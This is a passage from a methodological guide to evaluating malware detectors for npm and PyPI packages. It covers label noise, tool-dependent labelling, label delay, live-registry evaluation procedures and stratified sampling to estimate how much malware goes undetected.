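| Releases that reviewers judged not malicious | 1,367 | 6,420 |

When npm removes a malicious package, it leaves an empty placeholder version marked "0.0.1-security". Anyone who downloads the package later gets this placeholder, under a name that the advisories still list as malicious.

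Three experts then reviewed the remaining 7,787 releases. A release stayed in the dataset only if at least two experts agreed that it performed a recognisable malicious action. They rejected 17.6% of the releases, although all of them came from a malware collection or an advisory. The counts are not broken down by source, so they don't show whether the collections or the advisories had more errors.

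The review took about 287 expert-hours. If that is the total for all three experts, each averaged 44 seconds per release. This is fast, though many of the releases were near copies of each other.

It is also unclear how often the experts disagreed. Guo and colleagues report that all three agreed on 97.4% of the releases, which would leave about 200 disputed. They also report an average Cohen's kappa (agreement between two reviewers beyond what chance would produce) of 0.78. With 17.6% of the releases rejected, 97.4% unanimous agreement should give a kappa of about 0.94. A kappa of 0.78 would mean that the experts split on nearly 10% of the releases, or about 750. The agreement rate and the kappa may describe different stages of the review.

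### How wrong labels lower measured recall

Take a test set in which a share e of the items labelled malicious is really benign. The detector flags the real malware at its true recall r. If it flags the mislabelled items at its ordinary false positive rate f, then:

measured recall = (1 − e) × r + e × f

With an error rate of 17.6%, a true recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%:

0.824 × 95% + 0.176 × 1% = about 78%

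The detector misses 5% of the malware, though the test makes it look like 22%. Even a perfect detector would score only about 83% on this test.

Benign packages mislabelled as malicious probably look more suspicious than other benign packages, since somebody had a reason to report them. If the detector flagged 30% of these mislabelled packages instead of 1%, measured recall would be about 84%.

A tester who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

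r = (measured recall − e × f) / (1 − e)

To estimate e, someone has to read a random sample of the items labelled malicious. If 18 of 100 turn out to be benign, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so a useful correction may need a sample of several hundred items.

The formula also helps to judge whether wrong labels could explain the fall in recall from 95% to 68% on PyPI. For them to explain all of it, about 100 of the 354 releases labelled malicious in autumn 2024 would have to be benign. The spring results make that unlikely, because the final detector, with its threshold set for an FPR of 30%, flagged all but eight of the 216 releases labelled malicious. If it flagged 30% of the mislabelled releases and left the other 70% unflagged, at most about 11 of the 216, or 5%, could be mislabelled.

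If the autumn labels had the same error rate, the detector's true recall would be about 72% instead of 68%, so label errors would explain about four of the 27 points lost. Twice as many errors would explain about eight. This is a rough limit, because the detector may flag mislabelled releases more often than other benign ones. Still, most of the loss must have another cause.

### When the same errors are in the training data

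The formula for measured recall assumes that the detector treats mislabelled packages as benign. A detector trained on similar packages with the same wrong label will learn to flag them, and each one it flags will count as a success in the test.

The npm placeholders would be an extreme case, because they are nearly identical and easy to learn. They made up 16.2% of the deduplicated collection. Suppose a benchmark keeps them and a detector catches 80% of the real malware.

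| Training data | Placeholders flagged | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Without placeholders | 1% | 67% |
| With placeholders | 100% | 83% |

Both detectors are equally good at finding malware, but the test makes the first look 13 points worse than it is and the second three points better. A random split makes the second result likely because it puts placeholders in both the training and test data. Newly published malware doesn't include placeholders, so the second detector would lose its extra three points in a live test.

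Label errors that are harder to recognise can do more damage. For example, the benchmark and the live test may define "malicious" differently. If the benchmark labels removed packages as malicious, that class may include spam, and a detector trained on it will learn to flag spam. If the live test counts only confirmed malware as malicious, those alerts become false positives, which lowers recall at 1% FPR even if the packages haven't changed.

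The Google Play study concludes that its data had too little label noise to do much damage to a model trained on them. So it makes sense to measure the error rate before spending hundreds of hours cleaning the labels.

### Labels that depend on the tools under test

In the npm comparison, Guo and colleagues used two detectors, GuardDog and OSSGadget, to locate suspicious operations, and the reviewers judged only the code at those locations. The researchers then tested both detectors on the releases the reviewers had accepted.

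GuardDog found nothing in 647 of the 6,420 accepted releases, and OSSGadget found nothing in 542. GuardDog found something in the other 89.9% and OSSGadget in the other 91.6%, which are exactly the recall figures the comparison reports for them. The same tool output that guided the reviewers therefore determined the reported recall.

This favours the two tools if the reviewers rejected malicious releases because neither tool had pointed to the malicious part. Those releases would be left out of the test set instead of counting as misses, and a rival detector that would have caught them would get no credit.

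The bias is probably modest. The tools did not choose which releases entered the collection, and OSSGadget matches so many patterns that it flagged about 79% of even the benign packages. The reviewers therefore probably had a match to inspect in most releases, though not always in the malicious code. If a tenth of the 1,367 rejected releases were real malware in which GuardDog had found nothing, its recall would be 88.0% instead of 89.9%. If all of them were, it would be 74.1%.

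Reading a random sample of the rejected releases in full would narrow this range. If reviewers found no malware in a sample of 100, probably no more than about 3% of all rejected releases, or 41, would be malicious.

A tool can also influence the labels earlier, when samples are collected. Datadog, which makes GuardDog, supplied 935 of the 9,551 collected releases. It probably used GuardDog to find some of them, and GuardDog should do well on any malware it helped to find. Reporting recall separately for each source would show whether it does.

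*Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) ties labels to detection even more directly. It takes malicious packages from advisory databases, but it also labels packages by their features. In its example, a package counts as malicious if it contacts a domain flagged by VirusTotal (a service that checks files and web addresses with many antivirus programs) or runs a sensitive command such as curl, which downloads files. A detector that uses the same features can score well by learning the labelling rule. The rule would label a harmless installer that runs curl as malicious, and the test would count flagging it as a correct detection.

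Ideally, the tool under test plays no part in labelling the data. If that isn't possible, the tester can hide the detectors' verdicts from the reviewers and give them randomly chosen unflagged packages to read along with the flagged ones.

### Discarding samples with few antivirus votes

Researchers who label Android apps by antivirus votes have to choose how many votes make an app count as malicious. For the McNdroid dataset, Kamol and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it and benign if none did. They discarded apps with one to three votes as ambiguous.

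This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. Malware with few votes is malware that most antivirus programs miss, and a new detector may well miss it for the same reasons. In a made-up example, a dataset has 1,000 malicious apps:

| Antivirus votes | Malicious apps | Apps that the detector catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 800 | 760 | 95% |
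| One to three | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

Discarding the second group raises the reported recall from 84% to 95%. The rule can also make the FPR too low, because it removes benign apps that look suspicious enough to get one or two votes.

An antivirus-vote rule keeps the malware that other products already recognise, but the samples it leaves out may be the ones that matter in live use. The Windows detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested on real machines did badly partly because earlier filters had already removed the easy malware.

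Kamol and colleagues released the vote counts, so other researchers can repeat a test with different cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off from four votes to one would add the hard malware, but also benign apps that one antivirus program flagged by mistake. These mislabeled apps would also lower measured recall, so experts would need to check a sample of the low-vote apps to measure how much the hard malware lowers it.

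Automatic tools for finding wrong labels can remove hard cases in a similar way. One method in the Google Play study flags apps whose labels differ from a simple linear model's predictions. The researchers note that it will also flag correct labels if the model is too simple to represent the pattern. They do not recommend deleting or reversing the labels that such methods flag.

Uncertain samples can also stay in the training data with soft labels, which give a probability of being malicious instead of a firm yes or no. Kaya and colleagues combined soft labels with training that encourages the same verdict on different traces of one program, and recall on real machines rose from 49% to 52%. The test data still needs firm labels so that hits and misses can be counted.

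### Label delay

A label can also be wrong because the tester assigned it before the malware was discovered. In October 2026, the security companies Checkmarx and CloudSEK described MALFEX, a campaign on npm against Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026), the attacker had been publishing malicious packages since August 6, 2023, 38 months earlier. Some early packages may have been caught sooner, so 38 months is the longest possible delay rather than a typical one.

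The campaign's latest packages have more exact dates:

| Package | Published in 2026 | Removed from npm | Time on npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| native-runner, img-to-native | September 26 | September 28 | About 2 days |
| imgbundle | September 30 | October 7 | Nearly 8 days |
| cdn-img-fetch | September 26 | October 8 | About 12 days |
| imgdecode | September 30 | Still available on October 17 | More than 16 days |

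Three of these packages carried out one attack together. The package cdn-img-fetch downloaded a picture and extracted hidden data from it, img-to-native decrypted the data into a program, and native-runner started the program. A tester who took labels from npm's removals on October 5 would have labeled two of the packages malicious and the third benign. An expert who reviewed cdn-img-fetch alone might also have seen little harm in it.

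Other sources of labels also had gaps. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported on October 6 that some of the threats had no advisory. The security company SafeDep had analysed imgdecode by October 17, while npm still offered it for download. Combining advisories, removals and company reports would have given a tester more complete labels than any single source.

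Recall measured with early labels tends to be too high, because the malware that people find first is often the easiest to find. Suppose 100 malicious releases appear in a month. Analysts label 80 of them within a week and the other 20 within a year. The detector flagged 60 of the first group and six of the second, so its measured recall is 75% after a week and 66% after a year. The six flagged releases in the second group count as false alarms until analysts label them, so precision measured with early labels is too low.

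In Montaruli and colleagues' autumn PyPI data, the first releases had about 85 days to be labeled and the last ones only five. The labels held up when the researchers rechecked them months later, so the short wait probably did little harm there. MALFEX is a reason not to assume that a short wait is equally harmless in other datasets.

A fairer procedure gives every release the same waiting period, such as 90 days from publication, and records when each label appeared. Recalculating recall after six months or a year shows how much it depends on the wait, though neither step finds malware that nobody ever labels.

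### Popularity as evidence that a package is benign

Packages are usually labeled benign because nobody has reported them as malicious, so researchers prefer popular packages. Guo and colleagues also checked their 7,288 popular packages against the OSV and Snyk advisory databases and found no known malware among them.

A low download threshold does little to keep malicious packages out of the benign set. *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a total that averages about 5,100 downloads for each of the first eight MALFEX packages. If applied to npm, a rule like *MalGuard*'s, which requires a minimum age of 90 days and at least 1,000 downloads, could have accepted the older of these packages as benign. The 4,000 or 5,000 most downloaded packages, which Lopatkin and colleagues used, are a much safer choice.

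Attackers can also fake popularity. Five of the 18 measures in SourceRank, the Libraries.io score that failed on live PyPI data, depend on the web address listed for the package's source code. Nobody checks that the address belongs to the package, so an attacker can enter a famous project's address and get credit for its stars and contributors. Montaruli and colleagues found this trick in 15 malicious packages from autumn 2024. Those packages had an average SourceRank of 10, compared with 7.75 for benign packages on the same feed.

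The trick appeared in 7.0% of the live malware and 4.2% of the malware in MalwareBench. The researchers call it an emerging technique, but 15 packages are too few to establish that it has become more common, especially as several belonged to the same campaigns.

They also conclude that SourceRank cannot reliably select benign packages. This is true if the score has to separate the two classes by itself, since its F1 was only 14.9% even with the best possible cut-off for the live data. But F1 is low partly because malware is rare, which also makes it easier to assemble a nearly clean benign class. Known malware made up 0.43% of the live packages before any selection. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about a tenth of the malicious packages scored at least 7, the benign median. Keeping only packages that scored at least that high would therefore reduce the share of malware to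 about 0.1%.

Whether 0.1% matters depends on the threshold. If a share b of the items labelled benign is really malicious, then:

measured FPR = (1 − b) × f + b × r

The final PyPI detector had a recall of 83% at an FPR of 1% and 43% at an FPR of 0.1%. With that recall, malware hidden among the packages labeled benign would account for about 8% of the apparent false alarms at an FPR of 1% and about 30% at 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, someone therefore has to read the alerts on supposedly benign packages before counting them as false.

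## Running an evaluation on a live registry feed

A live evaluation runs a fixed detector on everything a registry receives over some period. It avoids many of the selection problems of a benchmark because the tester doesn't choose the packages, but it is hard to repeat because the registry deletes much of the malware within hours. The tester freezes the detector, fixes the threshold, archives every release, scores it immediately, reviews the alerts, and waits for later advisories before counting detected and missed malware.

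### Freezing the detector

Freezing a detector means saving everything that can affect its verdicts: the program, its rules or trained model, and any outside data it uses. If a tester rewrites a rule halfway through because of the first week's false alarms, the results come from two different detectors, the second of which was adjusted using test data.

Detectors that use language models need particular care. Guo and colleagues report that IntelGuard compares code with knowledge drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports. If its owners added reports during a live run, a new report might describe a package in the test.

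Some detectors are meant to be updated continually. *MalGuard* reports that its detector trains fast enough for daily updates. A live run can test such a detector if the tester fixes the update schedule in advance and records which version produced each score.

### Choosing the threshold from the reviewers' time

A threshold that works on a benchmark can produce far too many alerts on a live feed. Ladisa and colleagues trained a detector on npm and PyPI packages. In cross-validation on npm, it had 97.1% precision and 63.5% recall, which implies a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.2%. In their ten-day live trial, its FPR on npm was 9.3%, or 108 false alarms a day. On PyPI, the FPR rose from about 0.9% to 2.0%.

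Most of the false alarms were tiny packages that did almost nothing, perhaps uploaded to reserve a name or try out the registry. The researchers had drawn their benign training data from popular packages, so this is a clear case of benign shift.

It is safer to start from the number of alerts that someone has time to read. Suppose N releases arrive each week and a share p of them is malicious. A detector with recall r and false positive rate f then raises:

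alerts per week = N × (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Reviewers have to read the correct alerts as well as the false ones, so both parts use up their time.

Vu and colleagues obtained figures for PyPI from interviews in July and August 2022. An administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and an alert took about a minute to check. Each week PyPI received about 20,000 releases, and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. That left time to check about 20 alerts a week, or 0.1% of releases. A detector that caught all 20 malicious packages would use up the 20 minutes even if it raised no false alarms. One that caught half of them could raise ten false alarms a week, a false positive rate of 0.05%.

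PyPI's scanning pilot did not come close to this. It started in February 2020 with a single check, which used four rules to find suspicious imports and function calls in setup.py. When Vu and colleagues ran the rules on random PyPI packages, 14.9% triggered an alert. At 20,000 releases a week, that would mean about 3,000 alerts and 50 hours of reading. The administrators found that the checks had little or no value and disabled them two years after the pilot began.

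Vu, Newman and Meyers, in *Hunting malware on package repositories*, conclude that a registry needs a false positive rate of "effectively zero". The registry administrators considered even 0.01% too high. That rate would produce only two false alarms a week, so the time needed to review them can't be the administrators' whole objection. They also said that most malicious packages reach hardly any real users, and that other security work deserved their time more.

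The 20-minute figure is also old, and it comes from only three interviews, two of them with people from PyPI. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) counts 1,303 email threads sent to its security address between early March and mid-August 2023, or about 55 a week. Some were duplicates or had nothing to do with malware, but at a minute per thread, reading them all would have taken PyPI's four administrators nearly an hour a week between them.

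By spring 2025, Montaruli and colleagues were recording about 41 known malicious releases a week on PyPI. Someone who can read only 20 alerts a week would see at most 49% of these releases, even if the detector raised no false alarms. Grouping similar alerts helps a great deal, because a reviewer who has read one release from a campaign can confirm the others quickly. The 92 malicious releases that the team's detector caught at an FPR of 0.1% came from 22 campaigns, about four a week.

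To turn a time budget into a threshold, the tester runs the frozen detector on a few weeks of releases from just before the test. At the spring 2025 rate of about 17,400 releases a week, a budget of 20 alerts a week puts the threshold at the score that only 0.115% of releases exceed. This needs no labels, because reviewers read every alert, correct or not. With four weeks of data, about 80 releases score above the threshold, so sampling error alone could leave the true rate about four alerts a week above or below the budget, and a single large campaign could add more than that in a day.

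Researchers can usually read more alerts during a test than an operator could in daily use, so they can store every score and review alerts down to a looser threshold. This shows how recall changes with the number of alerts reviewed. But they should choose the main threshold before the run. Otherwise they can try several and report the one that makes the detector look best, which an operator can't do because they have to set a threshold before seeing next month's releases.

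### Archiving every release

The tester needs a copy of each release within minutes of its publication. PyPI found that in 2023 its administrators dealt with most malware reports within about eight hours. After they moved to a shared inbox, they answered 80% of the first 31 reports within an hour.

Suppose a program collects new releases once a day. It has a one in three chance of getting a malicious release's files if the release stays up for eight hours, and a 4% chance if it stays up for one hour. The lost releases are the ones other people found fastest. These are probably the easiest to detect, so losing them will tend to make measured recall too low.

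Mirrors can fill some of the gaps, but only with what they copied before the registry deleted it. Each release's publication time and all its files are also worth saving, since the malware may be in only one file.

The list of new releases has to be complete as well. PyPI provides one, but Ladisa and colleagues found nothing comparable for npm and used a feed of new packages from Libraries.io. In ten days they collected about 11,700 packages from npm and 19,600 from PyPI, although npm is much larger. A feed of new packages also leaves out new releases of existing ones, so an evaluation that relies on it would miss an attack on a library people already trust.

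### Scoring at once

Scoring packages promptly matters most for detectors that look up external information. If a detector checks a package's popularity or antivirus results, a score calculated a month later may reflect that someone has since found the malware.

A language model's training text can also include reports of the malware it is later tested on. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) describes PyGuard, which compares a package's actions with known patterns and gives unclear cases to a language model. The paper reports running PyGuard on PyPI from March to June 2024. The main model in its experiments has a knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024, so it can't have been in use in March. Either a different model scored the early packages, or the researchers scored them later with a model whose training text could have included reports of some of the malware.

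A detector that reads only a release's archived files gives that release the same score whenever it runs. Running it on releases as they arrive is still useful, because it shows whether the detector can keep up with the feed. Vu and colleagues found that Bandit4Mal, a rule-based tool, took a median of five seconds on popular packages but two and a half hours on one of them.

A live run therefore needs a time limit and a rule for packages that exceed it. The PyGuard study gave HERCULE an hour per package and counted any that took longer as benign. That made little difference there, since 109 of the 112 slow packages in the main test were benign. On a live feed, a malicious release that the detector fails to process should count as a miss, because nobody would have received an alert.

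### Reviewing the alerts

Reviewers should see the suspicious code but not the detector's score. Someone who knows that a package scored 0.99 will look harder for malware and may label a doubtful case malicious. This would inflate the measured precision, especially among the highest-scoring packages.

*MalGuard* reviewed its flagged packages fairly carefully. Two of the researchers read them separately, and an outside expert then checked them. But all three knew the detector had flagged every package they read, because nobody had mixed in unflagged ones.

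Reviewers also need a written definition of "malicious" before they start. Ladisa and colleagues found four packages that played a Rick Astley song during installation and counted them as malware, but npm and PyPI refused to remove them. The *MalGuard* reviewers counted the six prank packages they found as false alarms. If they had counted these as malware, precision would have been 82.6% instead of 78.5%.

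Demonstration attacks matter more. Researchers upload these packages to prove an attack would work, and the packages often send out only basic details about the computer that installs them. Montaruli and colleagues found 13 among the 92 malicious releases that their final detector caught. If those 13 had been counted as false positives, the detector's precision would have been about 46% instead of 53%.

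Some code is too well disguised for anyone to judge. Ladisa and colleagues counted four packages of this kind as false alarms. It would be better to list them as undecided and calculate precision twice, once counting them as malicious and once as false alarms.

### Waiting and counting

To measure recall, the tester needs to find the malicious releases that the detector missed, which reviewing alerts can't reveal. The tester waits for a set period, such as 90 days from each release's publication, and then looks up every archived release in the advisory databases, whether or not it raised an alert.

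The tester then counts hits, misses and false alarms, and reports recall, precision and the FPR that the fixed threshold produced. The tester should also separate out malware that only the tested detector found, because including it inflates recall. Suppose other people found 200 malicious releases and the detector flagged 120 of them, a recall of 60%. If the detector also found 40 that nobody else did, including them raises recall to 160 of 240, or 67%. The detector can't miss any of those 40, since they are known only because it flagged them. The 60% figure is therefore fairer, but the tester should report both.

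A tester who finds malware on a live feed has to report it promptly to protect users, so the registry's removal of the package or a new advisory may be a result of that report. The tester should keep a dated list of what they reported so that they don't mistake their own findings for independent ones.

### GuardDog's recall at different false positive rates

Comparing detectors by recall alone can favor the one that flags the most packages. In the PyGuard study's main test, the rules from PyPI's abandoned pilot caught 99.2% of the malware but also flagged about 88% of the benign packages. GuardDog caught 94.4% of the malware and flagged about 6% of the benign packages.

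Published figures for GuardDog itself vary so much that they hardly seem to describe the same tool:

| Test | Registry | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, MalwareBench | PyPI | 6.6% | 1% |
| *MalGuard*, held-out packages | PyPI | 82.6% | About 3.7% |
| PyGuard study, held-out packages | PyPI | 94.4% | About 6% |
| PyGuard study, newer packages | PyPI | 68.1% | About 6% |
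| Guo and colleagues, npm comparison | npm | 89.9% | About 2.5% |

Only Montaruli and colleagues set the FPR in advance. The other FPRs are calculated from the published precision and package counts, and the two 6% figures are approximate because the totals in their source paper don't quite match.

The registry can't explain the low 6.6% recall, since GuardDog caught between 68% and 94% of malicious packages in the other three PyPI tests. It may still have some effect. GuardDog had higher recall and a lower FPR on npm than in the *MalGuard* test on PyPI, but it uses different rules for the two registries, and the packages came from different collections.

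The stricter threshold explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Randomly discarding alerts from the *MalGuard* test until the FPR fell from 3.7% to 1% would reduce recall in the same proportion, from 82.6% to about 22%. A threshold should do at least as well as random discarding, so GuardDog's recall at 1% FPR on those packages should be at least about 22%. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 37% for the npm packages.

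The difference between 22% and 6.6% could come from the packages in MalwareBench, a different version of GuardDog, or the way rule-based tools score packages. If the score is the number of rules that match, it has only a few possible values. Requiring two matches might give an FPR of 2% and requiring three might give 0.2%, with nothing in between. A tester who needs an FPR of at most 1% then has to require three matches and accept much lower recall.

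Requiring more rule matches before flagging a package can also filter out malicious packages before benign ones. Vu and colleagues found that no malicious package triggered more than three alerts from the PyPI pilot's rules for setup.py, while one benign package triggered 45.

The two PyGuard tests come closest to isolating the effect of the packages, because they used the same tool and registry and had similar FPRs. GuardDog's recall was 26 points lower on the newer packages, almost the same loss that Montaruli and colleagues measured for their trained classifier. So handwritten rules can lose about as much recall as a trained model. However, the newer test also differed in that its malware came from OSV and its benign packages were a random sample of recent uploads, whereas the held-out benign packages were popular ones.

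To separate the effects properly, someone would have to run one version of GuardDog on npm and PyPI packages collected in the same way, and publish recall and false positive rate at every threshold.

### Published live runs

Few published live runs followed all the steps above. The longest run here is from *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Its detector, OSCAR, installs and executes each package in a sandbox. OSCAR monitored the internal npm and PyPI mirrors of Ant Group, a financial technology company. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

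| Run | Duration | Packages or releases | Alerts | Confirmed malicious | Precision | Recall measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladisa and colleagues, npm | 10 days, 2022 | 11,639 | 1,120 | 37 | 3.3% | No |
| Ladisa and colleagues, PyPI | 10 days, 2022 | 19,598 | 402 | 17 | 4.2% | No |
| Cerebro, PyPI | 7 months | – | – | – | About 18% | – |
| OSCAR, npm and PyPI mirrors | 18 months from January 2023 | – | – | 10,404 on npm, 1,235 on PyPI | – | No |
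| PyGuard, PyPI | March to June 2024 | 8,249 | 233 | 219 | At least 94% | – |
| *MalGuard*, PyPI | 39 days, 2024–2025 | 64,348 | 144 | 113 | 78.5% | No |
| Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI | 37 days, 2025 | 91,824 | 173 | 92 | 53.2% | Yes (42.6%) |

Ladisa and colleagues give their PyPI precision as 4.4%, but they divided the 17 correct alerts by the 385 false ones. Dividing by all 402 alerts gives 4.2%. The Cerebro figure comes second-hand from Montaruli and colleagues, who put it at 18.2% in one passage and 18.5% in another and don't give the counts behind it.

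The precision figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because the runs had different thresholds and different amounts of malware. A fairer starting point is the share of items that raised an alert, which was 2.1% for Ladisa and colleagues on PyPI, 0.22% for *MalGuard* and 0.19% for Montaruli and colleagues. The last two would have given reviewers similar amounts of work per release. *MalGuard* found about 18 malicious items per 10,000, and Montaruli and colleagues' detector found 10. That could mean that *MalGuard* is better, or that there was more malware on PyPI during its run that winter.

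PyGuard's 94% precision is much higher than the rest, but its feed was unusual. The paper reports 8,249 new PyPI packages during the three months. PyPI has since reported more than 130,000 new projects in a year, or over 32,000 per three months, so the run probably covered only a fraction of the new packages. At least 2.7% of the packages in the run were malicious, whereas known malware made up only 0.43% of the packages uploaded to PyPI in autumn 2024 (and 0.29% of the releases). High precision is far easier to achieve when more of the packages are malicious. The 94% is a minimum because it counts only the 219 malicious packages that were new to two advisory databases, and some of the other 14 alerts may have been for malware already listed there.

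### New discoveries and recall

Papers often present the number of previously unknown malicious packages as proof that a detector works in practice. It does show that the detector can find real malware, but it says nothing about recall, because it depends on two other things as well:

new discoveries = malware in the feed × recall × share of caught malware that nobody else has reported

The amount of malware varies widely from year to year. PyPI removed about 500 projects in 2020, 27,000 in 2021 and 12,000 in 2022, counting spam and other abuse as well as malware. A detector with the same recall every year could have found 50 times as many malicious packages in 2021 as in 2020.

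The number of new discoveries depends on how quickly other researchers report malicious releases. Suppose a feed contains 200 malicious releases. One detector catches 180 of them, but other researchers have already reported 150 of those, so it has 30 new discoveries. Another detector catches 80, of which others have already reported 20, so it has 60 new discoveries. The second detector has twice as many new discoveries as the first, even though its recall is 40% and the first detector's is 90%.

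The same problem affects scans of existing code. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 previously unknown malicious repositories among 120,000 on GitHub. Those could be nearly all the malicious repositories there or a small fraction of them.

*MalGuard*'s count of 113 confirmed malicious packages is just as hard to interpret. If 0.29% of its feed was malicious, as on PyPI in autumn 2024, it caught around 60% of about 187 malicious items. If the share was twice as high, it caught around 30%. Anyone with the list of the 64,204 items that raised no alert could look them up in the advisory databases and count how many are listed as malicious, which would give the number of known misses.

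Running a second detector on the same feed gives at least an upper limit on each detector's recall. Ladisa and colleagues ran two models on PyPI, one trained only on Python packages and the other on both Python and JavaScript packages. Together they found 20 malicious packages. The Python model found 15 of them, so its recall was at most 75%. The two-language model found 17, so its recall was at most 85%. Their real recall could be much lower, because the models used the same features and would tend to miss the same malware.

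## Estimating recall when some malware is never found

A live evaluation counts the malware that reviewers find among the alerts and the malware that other people report. If a malicious release raises no alert and nobody reports it, the evaluation counts it as benign instead of as a miss, so measured recall tends to be too high.

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. If doctors give the reference test only to patients whose scans look abnormal, they overlook some of the illness that the scan missed, and the scan's recall looks better than it is. In a lung scan study described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test.

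### How undiscovered malware would change the PyPI result

In autumn 2024, the detector that Montaruli and colleagues ran on PyPI caught 246 malicious releases and missed 108 known ones. It also left unflagged 120,832 releases that nobody had reported, and the researchers counted all of these as benign. They read every alert, so any undiscovered malware is almost certainly among those 120,832. If there are u undiscovered malicious releases, then:

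recall = 246 / (246 + 108 + u)

| Malicious share of the unreported releases | Undiscovered malware | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 67% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60 | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 121 | 52% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 362 | 34% |

At 1 in 1,000, PyPI would have had only a third more malware than anyone knew of, but the detector would have missed almost half of the total. Precision would still be 16.9%, because it depends only on the releases the detector flagged.

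Nobody knows which row is right. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined ten sources of malicious packages and found that 80% of the packages appeared in only one source. If most known malware appears in only one source, some malware probably appears in none. This is weak evidence because the sources cover different registries and years.

MalwareBench also contains only malware that somebody found, so the two recall figures, 95% and about 69%, are still comparable. But an operator wants to know the recall on all malware, which is probably lower than 69%.

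### Why a small random check proves little

A tester can look for missed malware by reading a random sample of the unflagged releases. Suppose they read 1,000 and find none. If a share p of the unflagged releases were malicious, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester still can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 1,000. In general, if a sample of n releases contains no malware, the upper limit on the malicious share is about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

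If the sample came from all the unflagged releases, including the known misses, a limit of 3 in 1,000 means at most about 363 misses in total and a recall of at least 40%. If it came only from the unreported releases, there could be 362 misses on top of the 108 known ones, and recall could be as low as 34%.

To show that recall was at least 60%, the tester would have to read about 6,500 unreported releases without finding any malware. At a minute each, that would take more than 100 hours, and it would probably take longer because no alert shows the tester where to look.

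Measuring the rate is even harder. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied the same problem for harmful social media posts in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels when the pool of posts is very large. For a pool of 120,832 releases, the number falls to about 53,000, which is still nearly half the feed.

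Small samples also tend to make recall look higher than it is. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a document search with a true recall of 25%, in which the tester reads 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest. The average estimate is 31%, because samples that happen to contain few misses raise the estimate a lot, and a sample with no misses gives an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have a reason to keep the sample small.

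A tester can avoid the false 100% by reporting an interval. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a weak assumption about the malware rate and updates it with the sample. The assumption is equivalent to having already seen half a malicious item and half a benign one. If a sample of 1,000 unreported releases contains no malware, the method gives an interval for recall of roughly 37% to 69%.

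### Sampling by score band

A better design uses the detector's own scores. Malware that the detector missed is more likely to be just below the threshold than at the bottom of the ranking, so the tester reads a larger share of the high-scoring releases:

1. Set aside the known misses and divide the remaining unflagged releases into bands by score.
2. Read a random sample from each band.
3. Multiply the malicious share of each sample by the number of releases in the band.
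4. Add up the bands to estimate the undiscovered malware.

If band h contains N_h releases and the tester reads n_h of them and finds m_h to be malicious, the estimate is:

u = sum over all bands of N_h × m_h / n_h

Here is a made-up example in which a tester reads 2,000 of the 120,832 unreported releases:

| Score band | Releases | Read | Malicious | Estimated malware in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
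| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 400 | 12 | 60 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 600 | 2 | 33 |
| Lowest | 108,832 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120,832 | 2,000 | 14 | 93 |

The estimated recall is 246 / (246 + 108 + 93), or 55%. Counting the 14 new finds as only 14 misses would give 67%, which is too high because each find stands for several releases that nobody read.

If the true numbers are 60, 30 and 10, using the bands gives an estimate with a standard error of about 42 releases, compared with 77 for a simple random sample of 2,000. A simple random sample would need about 6,500 reads to reach 42.

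The estimate is least certain in the lowest band. If the tester reads 1,000 releases there and finds no malware, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is 326 releases in a band of that size. The usual standard error formula misses this because it treats a band with no finds as having no uncertainty. The total error is smallest when the number of releases read in each band is proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of its labels. With the true numbers above, more than half the reading would go to the lowest band, although it contains only a tenth of the undiscovered malware.

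The tester doesn't know those standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues first read a small pilot sample from every band. They add one imaginary malicious item and one benign one to each pilot, so that no band's estimated malware rate is zero. In their test on six Reddit forums, sampling by band needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. The rates in those forums were between 1.5% and 7%, probably far higher than among unflagged packages.

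The gain depends on how well the scores separate the classes. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, where most relevant paragraphs score above 0.9. Reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) uses adaptive sampling instead of fixed bands, updating each item's chance of selection as items are labeled.

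The bands don't have to come from the detector under test. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide the labels. A second detector that works differently is a good choice, since it may give high scores to malware that the first ranks near the bottom. The tester can put a release in the top band if either detector gives it a high score.

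Searching the archive for copies of known malicious code is also worthwhile before sampling. Each piece of malware found this way counts as one known miss and is not scaled up, because the search was not random.

All these estimates assume that reviewers recognise malware when they read it. If they overlook a fifth of it, the estimate of undiscovered malware will be about a fifth too low.

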